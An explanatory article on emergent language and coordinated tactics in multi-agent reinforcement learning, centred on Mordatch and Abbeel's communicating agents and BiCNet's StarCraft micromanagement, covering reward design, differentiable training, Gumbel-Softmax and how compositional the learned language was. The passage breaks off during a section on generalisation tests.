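# Emergent language and combat tactics in multi-agent reinforcement learning

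## What would count as a behaviour that was not trained for?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn in a shared environment. They improve by trial and error, or by following the gradient of a reward (the direction in which small changes to the agents would raise their score). In March 2017, two research groups reported that agents trained this way had developed coordinated behaviour that nobody had shown them.

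*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) described simulated agents that moved around a flat world and had to get one another to the right places. The agents could broadcast symbols that had no meaning at the start. By the end of training, they had symbols for actions, landmark colours and other agents, and combined them into short messages. They learned this without human demonstrations or text.

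In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called BiCNet to control groups of units in the computer game StarCraft. They reported hit-and-run (attacking, retreating out of the enemy's reach, and attacking again), cover attacks (one unit draws the enemy's attention while others attack, and the roles then rotate) and focused fire (several units attack the same enemy to kill it sooner, ideally without wasting shots). They wrote that these tactics came about "without any supervisions such as human demonstrations or labelled data".

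Both results are old by the standards of machine learning, and later work has tested claims of both kinds. Whether the behaviour was "not trained for" depends on which of at least four things the phrase means, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### Agents, rewards and policies

At each time step an agent receives an observation, the part of the world it can sense, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network's numbers to increase the total reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where the system compares its output with a correct answer, nobody tells the agent which action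 was right.

In a standard two-agent task, only one agent knows the goal. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) places a "speaker" and a "listener" in a world with three landmarks of different colours. The speaker observes the colour of the correct landmark and can send messages. The listener can move and observes the landmarks, but it can learn which one is correct only from the speaker's messages. Researchers still use the task. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) trains agents on a version with episodes of 25 steps. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes a version in which the speaker has three possible messages and the listener has five possible moves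 (stay, left, right, up, down). Both agents in that version receive the same reward, the negative squared distance between the listener and the correct landmark.

The general form of such a problem is a cooperative Markov game with partial observation. It consists of

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment (where the listener is, where the landmarks are, which one is correct);
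- for every agent, a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations;
- a transition rule, which gives the next state, or the odds of each next state, from the present state and everybody's actions;
- a reward for each step, which depends on the state and the actions.

"Markov" means that the present state and actions are enough to settle what can happen next, with no need for earlier history. Observation is partial because no agent sees the whole state. The game is cooperative because the reward is shared: one score goes to the whole team, so that each agent gains from the success of the others. The task is to find the set of policies $\pi$ with the highest expected total

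$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ stands for the actions of all the agents at that step, $r$ is the shared reward and $T$ is the length of the episode. Current textbooks mostly use another name for this, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it in nearly the same terms, except that an agent's policy may draw on everything the agent has observed so far. That often matters, since a single glance may leave out what an agent needs.

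### Why signalling can pay when the reward contains no term for it

The speaker's reward depends only on a distance, with no bonus for sending a message or for sending a correct one. Signalling still increases the reward, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the increase.

Suppose the three landmarks are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and each is correct equally often. A listener without any information does best at the centre, where it is $1/\sqrt{3}$ from every corner and its reward is $-1/3$ per step. A listener that can tell which landmark is correct stands on it and scores 0. A usable signal therefore raises the listener's reward by $1/3$ per step once it has arrived, and the speaker gains the same amount because the reward is shared. If the speaker had a separate reward that did not depend on where the listener went, no message could change its score, and training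 would not favour one message over another. As the calculation roughly predicts, Mordatch and Abbeel found that without communication their agents all headed for the centre of the landmarks.

Symbols with no meaning can acquire one through training. Suppose that, by chance, the speaker sends symbol 2 slightly more often when the correct landmark is red, and the listener drifts slightly towards red after symbol 2. Episodes in which both happen score a little above average. Training strengthens both habits, each makes the other more rewarding, and eventually symbol 2 means red. Three symbols can pair with three colours in six equally good ways, and chance events early in training determine which one emerges. Lazaridou and Baroni's (2020) survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, calls communication emergent when the symbols start out with no meaning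 and no rules of use, as they do here. Such symbols are also grounded, meaning tied to things and actions in the agents' environment.

Even when a shared reward makes signalling worth learning, agents may not learn it and may get stuck with a worse habit. Lowe and colleagues compared several training methods on the task. With their own method, which gives each agent's trainer access to what all the agents observe and do, the listener reached the correct landmark 84.0% of the time. With DDPG, an established method that trains each agent separately, it did so 32.0% of the time. The DDPG speaker repeated one message whatever the colour, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle. They attribute this to early training, when a speaker that sends the right symbol still scores badly if the listener goes the wrong way.

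### Holistic and compositional languages

Three colours need only three messages. With a choice of two actions as well, going to a landmark or looking at it, there are six possible instructions. The table gives two made-up languages that cover them.

| Instruction | Holistic language | Compositional language |
|---|---|---|
| go to red | bim | ta ko |
| go to green | fosh | ta mi |
| go to blue | zul | ta re |
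| look at red | ged | su ko |
| look at green | warp | su mi |
| look at blue | nop | su re |
| **Separate signals to learn** | **6** | **5** |

A holistic language has a separate signal for each whole meaning, and the signals can't be broken into meaningful parts. In a compositional language, the meaning of a message is built from the meanings of its parts. Mordatch and Abbeel took this contrast from the linguist Simon Kirby. A practical sign of compositionality is that small changes in meaning tend to go with small changes in the signal (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*). Changing "go to red" to "go to green" replaces one of the two words in the right-hand column but the whole signal in the middle column.

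Under the formal definitions in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025), a holistic language is still unambiguous, because it gives every meaning its own signal, but it disregards the structure of what it encodes. It may even be the better choice in the small world of the table, where each instruction takes one symbol instead of the two that the compositional language needs, so the listener can understand and set off sooner. Natural languages mix holistic and compositional forms. De Ponte and colleagues give the example of English, where the rare verb "research" keeps its form in "I research" and "we researched", while the very common "be" turns into "am", "were" and "are".

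The advantage of composition grows with the number of things to say. Using five words instead of six whole signals saves little, but ten colours and five actions would need fifty whole signals and only fifteen words. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), a post accompanying Mordatch and Abbeel's results, describes a real holistic code in which agents with a large vocabulary came to use a single word for "red agent, go to blue landmark". The post notes that the vocabulary for such a code grows exponentially with the length of the sentences it replaces.

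Composition also helps with messages that an agent has never met. A listener that has learned "su" from "look at red" and "re" from "go to blue" has what it needs to work out "su re" the first time. Knowing only some of the words still helps, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) treats this as a general property of compositional languages. A listener that understands "re" but not "su" can at least tell that the instruction concerns the blue landmark, while "nop" can't be partly understood in this way.

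### Teamwork in a StarCraft battle

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Peng and colleagues left out the economy and began with two small armies facing each other, for instance five marines against five. Micromanagement is the short-term control of individual units in such a battle. Each unit loses health with every hit and dies when it has none left. In the vocabulary above, each unit on the learning side is an agent and each battle is an episode. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy.

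Peng and colleagues first define the reward as the average health the enemies lost in a time step minus the average health their own side lost, then refine it into a separate score for each unit. The initial reward has no term for tactics, but it can still favour them. Suppose two learning units face two enemies with 2 points of health each. Every unit on either side removes 1 point of health per step, all shots land at the same moment, and the learning units have enough health to survive. If they fire at different enemies, both enemies last two steps and deal 4 points of damage in total. If they fire at the same enemy, it dies in the first step, and the enemies deal only 3 points. The enemies lose 4 points of health either way, so after averaging over the two units on each side, the total reward is 0.5 for focused fire and 0 for split fire.

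### Four senses of "not trained for"

Someone who says that agents were not trained for a behaviour may mean any of the following.

- *No demonstrations.* The agents never saw the behaviour, whether in recordings, in text or in another program's play.
- *No reward for the behaviour itself.* No reward term, that is, no component added into the total score, pays for it directly.
- *No design choice that favours it.* Nothing that the designers decided about the environment, the reward or the network makes the behaviour likelier than its alternatives.
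- *Not foreseen.* The designers did not expect it.

The absence of demonstrations is the easiest to check, by looking at what went into training. The agents of 2017 had no demonstrations, unlike many of today's. Amato describes teams of large language models that cooperate without further learning, including in a cooking game where only one agent knows the recipe. The game is structured like that of the speaker and the listener, but these models had learned to talk from human text before it began.

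Reading the reward formula shows whether a behaviour was directly rewarded, but a term in the formula can also favour a behaviour indirectly. For example, a penalty for each different symbol a team uses would favour the five-word language in the table over the six-word one, even though the penalty does not refer to composition. If composition appeared under such a penalty, it would not have been directly rewarded, but a design choice would still have favoured it.

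The design sense is very demanding if taken literally, because everything agents learn depends on the world somebody built for them. It becomes useful when applied to a single design choice, because researchers can change that choice, retrain the agents, and check whether the behaviour still appears.

Whether a behaviour was foreseen depends on the designers, not the agents. It is also hard to establish afterwards, because few researchers write down their predictions before training starts. Sometimes researchers can predict a behaviour from theory. Amato cites the result that when messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without noise, a team can do no better than to have every agent share all its observations at each step. A researcher who knew this would expect a team that learned well to develop useful signals, but would not expect any particular words.

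Mountain Car, a single-agent problem that dates back to Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis, shows how much these senses can differ. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. In the version on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the engine can change the car's velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope reduces it by 0.0025. A car that only accelerates to the right stalls and rolls back. Successful agents learn to reverse up the left-hand slope first and come down with enough momentum to climb the other side.

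In the Mountain Car task, an agent can learn to reverse by trial and error alone, without demonstrations or any reward for reversing. It loses one point per time step until it reaches the flag, whichever way it moves, and because an episode stops after 200 steps, every failed attempt scores −200. By these two standards, nobody trained the car to reverse. But the task's designers chose an engine weaker than gravity. Raising the engine's force from 0.001 to 0.003 would let the car drive straight up, which would remove the reason for reversing. The designers knew this, since they wanted a problem that can be solved only by first moving away from the goal.

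A behaviour can also surprise its designers even though one of their own choices favoured it. OpenAI reports that the agents in the language experiments at one stage referred to landmarks by position, with words for "top-most" and "left-most", when the researchers had wanted them to use colours. The agents could do this because they shared a coordinate system. When the researchers gave each agent its own frame of reference, the agents switched to colour words.

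## How were Mordatch and Abbeel's agents trained to communicate?

Besides giving each agent a private frame of reference, Mordatch and Abbeel shaped the language by choosing what the agents could see, how many symbols they had, the penalty for using a symbol, and how information about success reached the agent that had spoken. They made several of these choices after earlier training runs produced languages they did not want.

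### A flat world with private goals

Agents and landmarks sit on a flat surface, and each has a position, a colour and a shape. Landmarks stay where they are. An agent can push itself in any direction and turn its gaze to any point. If $\mathbf{p}$ is its position and $\dot{\mathbf{p}}$ its velocity, the simulator computes the next values as

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{p} + \dot{\mathbf{p}}\,\Delta t, \qquad \dot{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{next}} = \gamma\,\dot{\mathbf{p}} + (\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f})\,\Delta t,$$

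where $\mathbf{u}$ is the agent's own push, $\mathbf{f}$ is the force from collisions, $\Delta t = 0.1$ is the length of a time step, and $\gamma = 0.5$ is the share of its velocity that the agent keeps. An agent that pushes steadily settles at a speed of $0.2\,\mathbf{u}$, so a journey takes time. The team's score adds up over all the steps of an episode, which makes an early instruction more useful than a late one.

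Every agent has a private goal that specifies an action (go to, look at, or do nothing), a place, and the agent that must act, which can be the goal's owner or another agent. If the red agent's goal is for the blue agent to go to a certain place, the blue agent can't find this out directly. In the main experiments the agents also can't see one another, so they can't point or lead the way and can only communicate goals through symbols. The simulator never assigns conflicting goals.

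Each goal specifies a place as a position rather than a description such as "the green landmark". Sending that position to another agent wouldn't help, because each agent measures positions relative to itself and in its own randomly rotated frame. Agent $i$ observes an object at $\mathbf{p}_j$ as $R_i(\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i)$, where $R_i$ is its private rotation. Suppose a landmark is at (1, 0), the red agent is at (0, 0) with no rotation, and the blue agent is at (2, 0) with a rotation of 90 degrees. The red agent observes the landmark at (1, 0), one unit to the right, while the blue agent observes it at (0, −1), one unit down. Both observe the same colour. Since goal positions always coincide with landmarks, an agent can communicate the place with a word for the landmark's colour, though not with a word for a direction. The agents have to learn the connection between goal positions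 and landmarks for themselves.

At each step an agent may broadcast one of 20 symbols or stay silent. Each symbol is a list of 20 numbers with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so all pairs of symbols are equally different at the start. Every utterance carries a small penalty, which Mordatch and Abbeel compare to the physical effort of speaking. OpenAI gives the more practical reason that earlier agents tended to repeat one symbol with gaps in between, a kind of Morse code that was hard to decipher and not compositional. The penalty, together with a preference for finishing quickly, led agents to use more symbols and repeat them less.

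### One episode, step by step

For example, a world might contain a red agent, a blue agent and three landmarks. The red agent's goal is for the blue agent to go to the green landmark.

1. The simulator places the agents and landmarks, gives each agent its random orientation, and hands out the goals.
2. Each agent receives its observation, which consists of the landmarks in its own frame, the symbols that the others broadcast one step earlier, its own memory and its own goal.
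3. The agent's network outputs a push, a gaze direction, a symbol or silence, and a change to its memory.
4. The simulator moves everything forward by one time step and delivers the symbols to all the other agents.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

After training, the red agent might send symbol 14, meaning "go to", at the first step and symbol 3, meaning "green", at the second. An agent can send only one symbol per step, so the blue agent needs its memory to combine the two. It can start moving after the first symbol, before it knows the destination.

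All the agents run copies of the same network. Mordatch and Abbeel don't assign the roles of speaker and listener, so the network has to learn both. Because the agents share a network, two agents with the same observation and memory would choose their symbols with the same probabilities, so they never have to reconcile separate languages.

The network handles varying numbers of agents and landmarks by reusing its parts. Each incoming stream of symbols is processed by its own copy of one small module, and all the copies share the same weights. A different module is copied in the same way for landmarks. The network then pools the results into two lists of 256 numbers, one for symbols and one for physical objects, and a final module combines them with the agent's goal to choose what to do. Each memory attached to the communication and output modules holds 32 numbers. This structure doesn't assign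 meanings to symbols, but it lets the agents apply what they learn in a small world to a larger one.

### Backpropagation through the whole world

Mordatch and Abbeel chose not to use model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner has no model of how the world works and instead tries actions and estimates from the resulting scores how to improve. They considered two such methods. Q-learning estimates the future reward for each possible action. They judged that this estimate would become unmanageable because its size grows with the square of the number of symbols. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, using estimates from a sample of episodes. These estimates can vary widely between samples, and when agents send several symbols in a row, it is hard to work out which one helped.

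Mordatch and Abbeel wrote the entire simulation, including the physics, the messages and every agent's network, as one long differentiable calculation, meaning that a small change in any input produces a small, computable change in the result. They smoothed out collisions, which are otherwise abrupt. The computer could then run an episode forwards and use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to neural networks, to work backwards from the final score and calculate how every adjustable number in the network affected it. Each round of training used a new batch of 1,024 random worlds.

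A toy version with one landmark on a line shows what this adds. The landmark is at 1 and the listener starts at 0. The speaker sends a number $m$, the listener moves to $wm$, and the shared reward is $R = -(1 - wm)^2$. If $m = 0.2$ and $w = 0.5$, the listener stops at 0.1 and the reward is −0.81. The derivatives are

$$\frac{dR}{dm} = 2w(1 - wm) = 0.9, \qquad \frac{dR}{dw} = 2m(1 - wm) = 0.36.$$

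Both derivatives are positive, so the speaker should send a larger number and the listener should react more strongly. Neither agent has to try alternatives to discover this. But if the listener ignores the message ($w = 0$), the first of these derivatives is zero and the speaker gets no guidance. The method makes it much easier to improve a signal, but only once the listener reacts to it.

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar methods that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, a year before Mordatch and Abbeel's work. In RIAL, agents learned messages from the team's reward, like any other action, and this was not enough in most environments. DIAL passed gradients from the agent receiving a message to the agent sending it, and was more successful. Mordatch and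 Abbeel extended this approach to the agents' movements and to the physics.

Mordatch and Abbeel's doubts about model-free learning look justified by the results they got with Lowe and other colleagues in the same kind of world. After 25,000 episodes of the speaker-listener task, listeners trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, reached the correct landmark 13.6% of the time. Those trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, reached it 24.8% of the time. Policy-gradient methods could learn an easier version in which the listener only had to name what the speaker saw, within a single step. The group also proved that the difficulty grows with the number of agents in a simple case where $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and get a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single trial then points training in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which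 is one in eight for three agents and about one in a thousand for ten.

The same experiments also show that a differentiable simulation isn't necessary, since Lowe and colleagues' own method succeeded far more often without one. They objected that the earlier approach requires a differentiable model of the world and assumptions about how the agents interact. Mordatch and Abbeel could meet that requirement because they had written the simulated world themselves.

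OpenAI calls the training reinforcement learning, which is accurate in the sense that the agents learned to increase a reward. But the training procedure also used exact information about the physics and about how each listener would react to a slightly different message, so the agents did not develop their words by trial and error alone. This information was available only during training; afterwards, each agent acted on its own observations.

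Learning a signalling system from reward alone remains difficult. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes the learning signal as sparse and noisy, and the resulting protocols as often brittle. Emergent-language research usually trains relatively small networks together with their messages, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language-model agents through their internal representations. Much of the current work on communication between agents instead starts from large pretrained models and tries to pass on what those models already represent.

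### How a discrete symbol can have a gradient

Choosing a symbol breaks the chain of derivatives that backpropagation needs. The network gives each symbol a probability, and a random draw picks one. If the probability of symbol 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw will usually pick the same symbol, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally it picks a different symbol, and then the result jumps and has no derivative. In both cases, backpropagation can't be used to work out whether the speaker should have made symbol 3 more likely.

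Mordatch and Abbeel used a technique that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, had published a few months before. During training, it replaces the chosen symbol with a blend of all $K$ symbols, in which symbol $k$ has the weight

$$G_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + \varepsilon_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big((\log p_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = -\log(-\log u_k).$$

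Here $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to symbol $k$, $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each symbol, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature.

The formula builds on an older result. Adding this noise, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, to the logarithm of every probability and picking the symbol with the largest total selects each symbol with exactly the probability $p_k$. All the randomness is then in the numbers $u_k$, which don't depend on the network. The only remaining obstacle is picking the largest total, so the formula replaces that step with the softmax function, which gives the largest total the most weight and the others some.

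For example, suppose three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the logarithms of the probabilities gives −0.59, 0.00 and −1.91, so an ordinary draw would pick the second symbol, which has the highest total. At a temperature of 1, the listener instead receives a blend of 33% of the first symbol, 59% of the second and 9% of the third. If the speaker's network makes the second symbol slightly likelier, its share rises slightly, and backpropagation can compute the effect on the reward. At a temperature of 0.1, the second symbol would make up 99.7% of the blend.

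A low temperature makes the blends look like real symbols, but the gradients then vary a lot from one sample to the next. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but the messages are less like symbols. Jang and colleagues generally started high and lowered the temperature during training. Mordatch and Abbeel kept it at 1 throughout, as Jang and colleagues had done in one experiment. Maddison, Mnih and Teh, who found the same technique independently and published it as *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), did not find it important to lower the temperature. They also note that the gradients are correct for the blended problem but biased for the original one with real symbols.

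A language learned with blends might therefore fail with real symbols, especially if the agents had learned to encode extra information in a blend's exact proportions. Mordatch and Abbeel checked this by switching to real symbols after training. The average reward for the physical task fell from −0.332 to −0.392. Agents that could not communicate scored about −0.92, so the agents kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of communication after the switch.

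*Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) says Gumbel-Softmax later became the default way of training discrete messages, but criticises it for limiting what a symbol can convey and making training less accurate. It is not clearly the best choice. Vanneste and colleagues compared five such techniques, partly on descendants of Mordatch and Abbeel's world. On one version of the speaker-listener task, Gumbel-Softmax averaged −14.1 and the best technique −13.1, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either. On a version with several listeners, Gumbel-Softmax was one of only two techniques that did well. Vanneste and colleagues recommend a different technique, mainly because it was the only one that did not fail in any of their tests.

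### A reward for making goals clear

Even with usable gradients, agents in the more complex worlds got stuck in poor solutions. Mordatch and Abbeel therefore gave them another task. While it processes the symbols from agent $j$, agent $i$ also produces a guess $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_{i,j}$ of agent $j$'s goal $\mathbf{g}_j$. At the end of the episode, the team receives

$$r_g = -\sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{g}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{g}_j \right\rVert^2,$$

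which is zero if every agent has guessed every other agent's goal and falls as the guesses get worse. The agents don't use the guesses to decide what to do. But the gradient of $r_g$ runs back through the listener's network to the speaker, so training favours messages from which a listener can recover the speaker's goal.

This matters for the claim that nobody trained the agents to communicate. Mordatch and Abbeel write that there were no explicit goals for language use, "such as making correct utterances", and no term rewards a particular symbol. But when the agents can't see each other, they can learn each other's goals only from messages, so in those experiments $r_g$ is in effect a reward for informative messages. The speaker and listener of the previous section had a reason to communicate only because their reward depended on the distance to the landmark. These agents had that reason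 too, but $r_g$ also rewarded communication more directly.

The term does not specify the form of the messages. A holistic signal that identifies the whole goal receives the same reward as two words that together identify it. Words may still have a slight advantage, because the squared error is summed over the parts of the goal, so an agent that has understood only the action guesses better than one that has understood nothing.

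### A penalty for large vocabularies

According to OpenAI, the agents "frequently invented languages that didn't display the compositional traits we wanted", so the researchers adjusted the experiment to encourage composition. To discourage a separate signal for every instruction, Mordatch and Abbeel tried lowering the maximum number of symbols, but training got stuck with languages that used the same symbol for different concepts. They kept the maximum at 20 and added a reward term that penalizes rare symbols.

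The probability that the formula assigns to symbol $c_k$ depends on how often the agents have used it:

$$p(c_k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1},$$

with $n$ standing for the total count of symbols uttered, $n_k$ for the count of $c_k$ alone, and $\alpha$ for a constant that leaves room for new symbols. The counts cover all agents, all time steps and all the worlds in a batch. The reward term is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over everything the agents utter:

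$$r_c = \sum_{i,t,k} \mathbb{1}[\mathbf{c}_i^t = c_k]\,\log p(c_k).$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if agent $i$ used symbol $c_k$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, the term penalizes every utterance, and it penalizes rare symbols more than common ones. This discourages synonyms. If the agents have two interchangeable words for red and use each half the time, dropping one doubles the frequency of the other and reduces the penalty for each mention of red by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

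Whether it also favours composition is less obvious, but a calculation that is not in Mordatch and Abbeel's paper helps to answer the question. The calculation uses the world of three colours and two actions, with six equally frequent instructions. It assumes that the agents have spoken enough times that $\alpha$ no longer matters, and it does not count silence.

- With a holistic code, each of the six signals makes up 1/6 of all utterances. A message is one signal and scores $\log(1/6) \approx -1.79$.
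- With a compositional code, half of all the words are action words and half are colour words. Each of the two action words makes up 1/4 of the total and each of the three colour words 1/6. The average word scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/6) \approx -1.59$. But a message needs two words and scores −3.18.

The compositional code scores better per word but worse per message. The reward term sums over all utterances, so it depends on the score per message, and a two-word message also incurs the penalty for speaking twice. With $a$ actions and $c$ colours, the holistic message scores $-\log(ac)$ and the compositional one $-\log(4ac)$, so the gap is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ however large the world is. The reward term encourages agents to reuse words, but by itself it does not make a compositional language the better choice.

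The idea behind the penalty came from a model of how human language evolved, in which size does matter. Its fullest account is by Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*. People in the model learn words from one another, and a word survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other on average. Rare words die out because too few learners hear them. A language with a separate signal for every event has many rare words, so it suffers most when there is a lot to talk about. With $n$ objects and $m$ actions, all combinations possible, and words as easy to memorise as whole signals, composition wins if

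$$\frac{m^2 n + m n^2}{m^2 + mn + n^2} > 2.$$

For three colours and two actions, the left side is 30/19, or about 1.58, so the holistic language wins. For four colours and four actions, it is about 2.67, so the compositional language wins. Mordatch and Abbeel adopted the principle that popular words survive, but did not include learners who never hear the rare ones. Those learners gave composition its advantage in larger worlds.

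### Many different worlds at once

Mordatch and Abbeel credit the penalty with only part of the result. They also credit training the agents on many kinds of world at the same time, including some in which the context made most of the goal clear. The speaker needs to convey just the action if there is only one landmark, and just the colour if there is only one possible action. In these easy worlds, the agents develop separate symbols for "go to", "look at", "red" and so on, which they can then combine in worlds with several landmarks and several actions.

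Applying the penalty formula to such a mixture shows how the two explanations could combine, though this calculation is not in the paper either. In this example, a third of the messages come from worlds where only the colour is unclear, a third from worlds where only the action is unclear, and a third from worlds where both are. As before, everything within a group is equally frequent.

| Code | Different signals | Average score per message |
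|---|---|---|
| One signal for each full instruction, used in every world | 6 | −1.79 |
| Separate words, combined where both parts are unclear | 5 | −2.12 |
| Separate words in the easy worlds, six extra signals where both parts are unclear | 11 | −2.29 |

The fully holistic code still has the best score, but to reach it the agents would have to learn six signals in worlds where two or three are enough, including different signals for "look at red" and "look at green" when only one landmark is present. Mordatch and Abbeel report that agents trained in such simple worlds formed no symbols for what was already clear. Once separate words exist, the relevant choice is between the last two rows of the table, and there the penalty does favour combining words if the deduction for speaking the additional ones is small enough.

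On this account, the order in which agents learn things matters as much as the final score. The explanation is plausible. It predicts that agents trained only in the hardest worlds, with the same penalty, would be more likely to develop a holistic code, which has one symbol for each combination of agent, action and landmark. The 20-symbol limit could complicate a test of this prediction, because three agents, three actions and three landmarks can combine in 27 ways.

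## What language did the agents develop, and how compositional was it?

Communication raised the agents' test score from −0.920 to −0.392, removing about 57% of the penalty. Even perfect understanding would have left the score below zero, because travelling takes time. The gain is good evidence that the messages carried useful information, but it doesn't show how they were structured, since a team with a separate signal for every instruction could have scored just as well. Mordatch and Abbeel looked for evidence of composition in the messages themselves.

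### Words for colours, actions and agents

The agents developed words only for things that varied. In worlds with two agents, several landmarks and several actions, they used one symbol for each landmark colour and one for each action. They had no names for each other, because each agent had only one possible listener. With three agents, they also developed a symbol for each agent.

Mordatch and Abbeel also tracked how many symbols the agents used during training. The agents tried many symbols early and then settled on what the paper calls "the appropriate compositional word counts". The table shows the calculated counts for the three kinds of world they plotted, alongside the number of symbols needed if each instruction had its own.

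| World | One word per action, landmark or agent | One symbol per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 1 action, 3 landmarks | 3 | 3 |
| 2 agents, 2 actions, 3 landmarks | 5 | 6 |
| 3 agents, 3 actions, 3 landmarks | 9 | 27 |

Only the last row clearly separates the two kinds of language, and even there, a count of nine symbols would not prove composition. Nine symbols make 81 ordered pairs, so the agents could have given each of the 27 instructions an arbitrary pair in which neither symbol meant anything by itself. Proving composition requires evidence from the messages that a symbol keeps its meaning when its neighbours change.

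In a typical two-agent episode, each agent told the other to go to a landmark. The green agent broadcast GOTO and then GREEN, while the blue agent broadcast GOTO and then BLUE.

In one three-agent episode, the red agent told the blue agent to go to the red landmark by broadcasting GOTO, RED and BLUE-AGENT, one symbol per step. During the same steps, the blue agent broadcast RED-AGENT, GREEN and LOOKAT to tell the red agent to look at the green landmark. The green agent stayed silent. Mordatch and Abbeel explain that an agent whose goal concerns only itself already knows what to do and has no need to announce it.

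The words in capitals are Mordatch and Abbeel's labels for the arbitrary symbols the agents exchanged. A literal transcript of the red agent's message would read something like "symbol 14, symbol 6, symbol 11". OpenAI says the researchers chose English words that captured each symbol's meaning, to make the results easier to interpret. The symbols for BLUE-AGENT and BLUE have no more in common than any other two, so the labels can mislead a little by making BLUE-AGENT look like a compound that contains BLUE.

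### Does the language have a syntax?

Mordatch and Abbeel say in their abstract that the language has "a defined vocabulary and syntax". Syntax usually means rules for combining words, and word order is the obvious place to look for them.

With two agents, the action word typically came first, because the listener could then set off before it knew the destination. It headed for the centroid of all the landmarks (their average position) and turned towards one of them when the colour arrived. The centre was the best place for an uninformed listener in the earlier example of three landmarks in a triangle, and a short calculation, not in the paper, extends this to any arrangement. If the destination $L$ is equally likely to be any of the landmarks and $c$ is their centroid, the expected squared distance from a point $x$ is

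$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - L\rVert^2 = \lVert x - c\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert L - c\rVert^2.$$

The second term doesn't depend on where the listener stands, and the first is zero at the centroid.

With three agents, Mordatch and Abbeel report "no set ordering to word utterances". In the exchange above, one message begins with the action and the other ends with it. They don't say why the order loosened, but timing could explain this too. When there are two possible listeners, an early GOTO doesn't indicate which one should move until the name follows. An early LOOKAT also saves less time, because an agent in this simulator can shift its gaze to any point in a single step.

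On either account, order affects when the listener can begin but doesn't change the instruction. GREEN followed by GOTO would still send the listener to the green landmark. In English, word order can change the meaning, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which use the same words for different events. None of the messages that Mordatch and Abbeel print uses order this way.

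They compare the language to case marking, in which the form of a word shows its role in the sentence. In Latin, the ending of a noun can show who is chasing and who is being chased, wherever the noun stands. The comparison partly fits, because the agents had different words for the red landmark and the red agent, so a listener could tell the place from the agent that had to act, whatever the word order. But a Latin speaker can put a familiar ending on a new noun, while the agents had no ending to reuse and had to learn all six colour words separately.

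The remaining syntax resembles a form with three blanks, for an action, a place and an agent. The speaker fills them in any order and leaves out whatever the listener already knows. Each word rules out some possible instructions, and the message means whatever is left. In the largest world, which has 27 possible instructions, GOTO narrows them to nine, RED to three, and BLUE-AGENT to one.

Philosophers and linguists call a language trivially compositional when the meaning of a whole expression is the intersection of the meanings of its parts. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) gives Mordatch and Abbeel's language as a probable example and contrasts it with the English phrase "good cook". A blue circle is both blue and a circle, but a good cook need not be both a cook and a good person. What "good" contributes depends on the word it modifies, and nothing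 in the agents' language works that way.

The task gave the agents little reason to develop more complex syntax. *Paying Attention to Function Words* (2019) reports a proof about signalling tasks in which the receiver has to recover one target from a fixed set. When communication is optimal, the receiver treats a sequence of symbols roughly as a list joined by "and", and the language has no function words (words like "not" or "of", which act on other words). Mordatch and Abbeel's agents faced much the same problem, since every goal consisted of one action, one place and one agent. Mordatch and Abbeel wrote that they wanted to try more actions, which would call for more complex syntax.

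### Worlds the agents had never met

Mordatch and Abbeel put the trained agents into several situations that had not come up in training.

The agents never went towards landmarks added in new colours. When several agents shared a colour, all of them carried out an order addressed to that colour. These results suggest that the words stood for colours in general rather than for particular objects.

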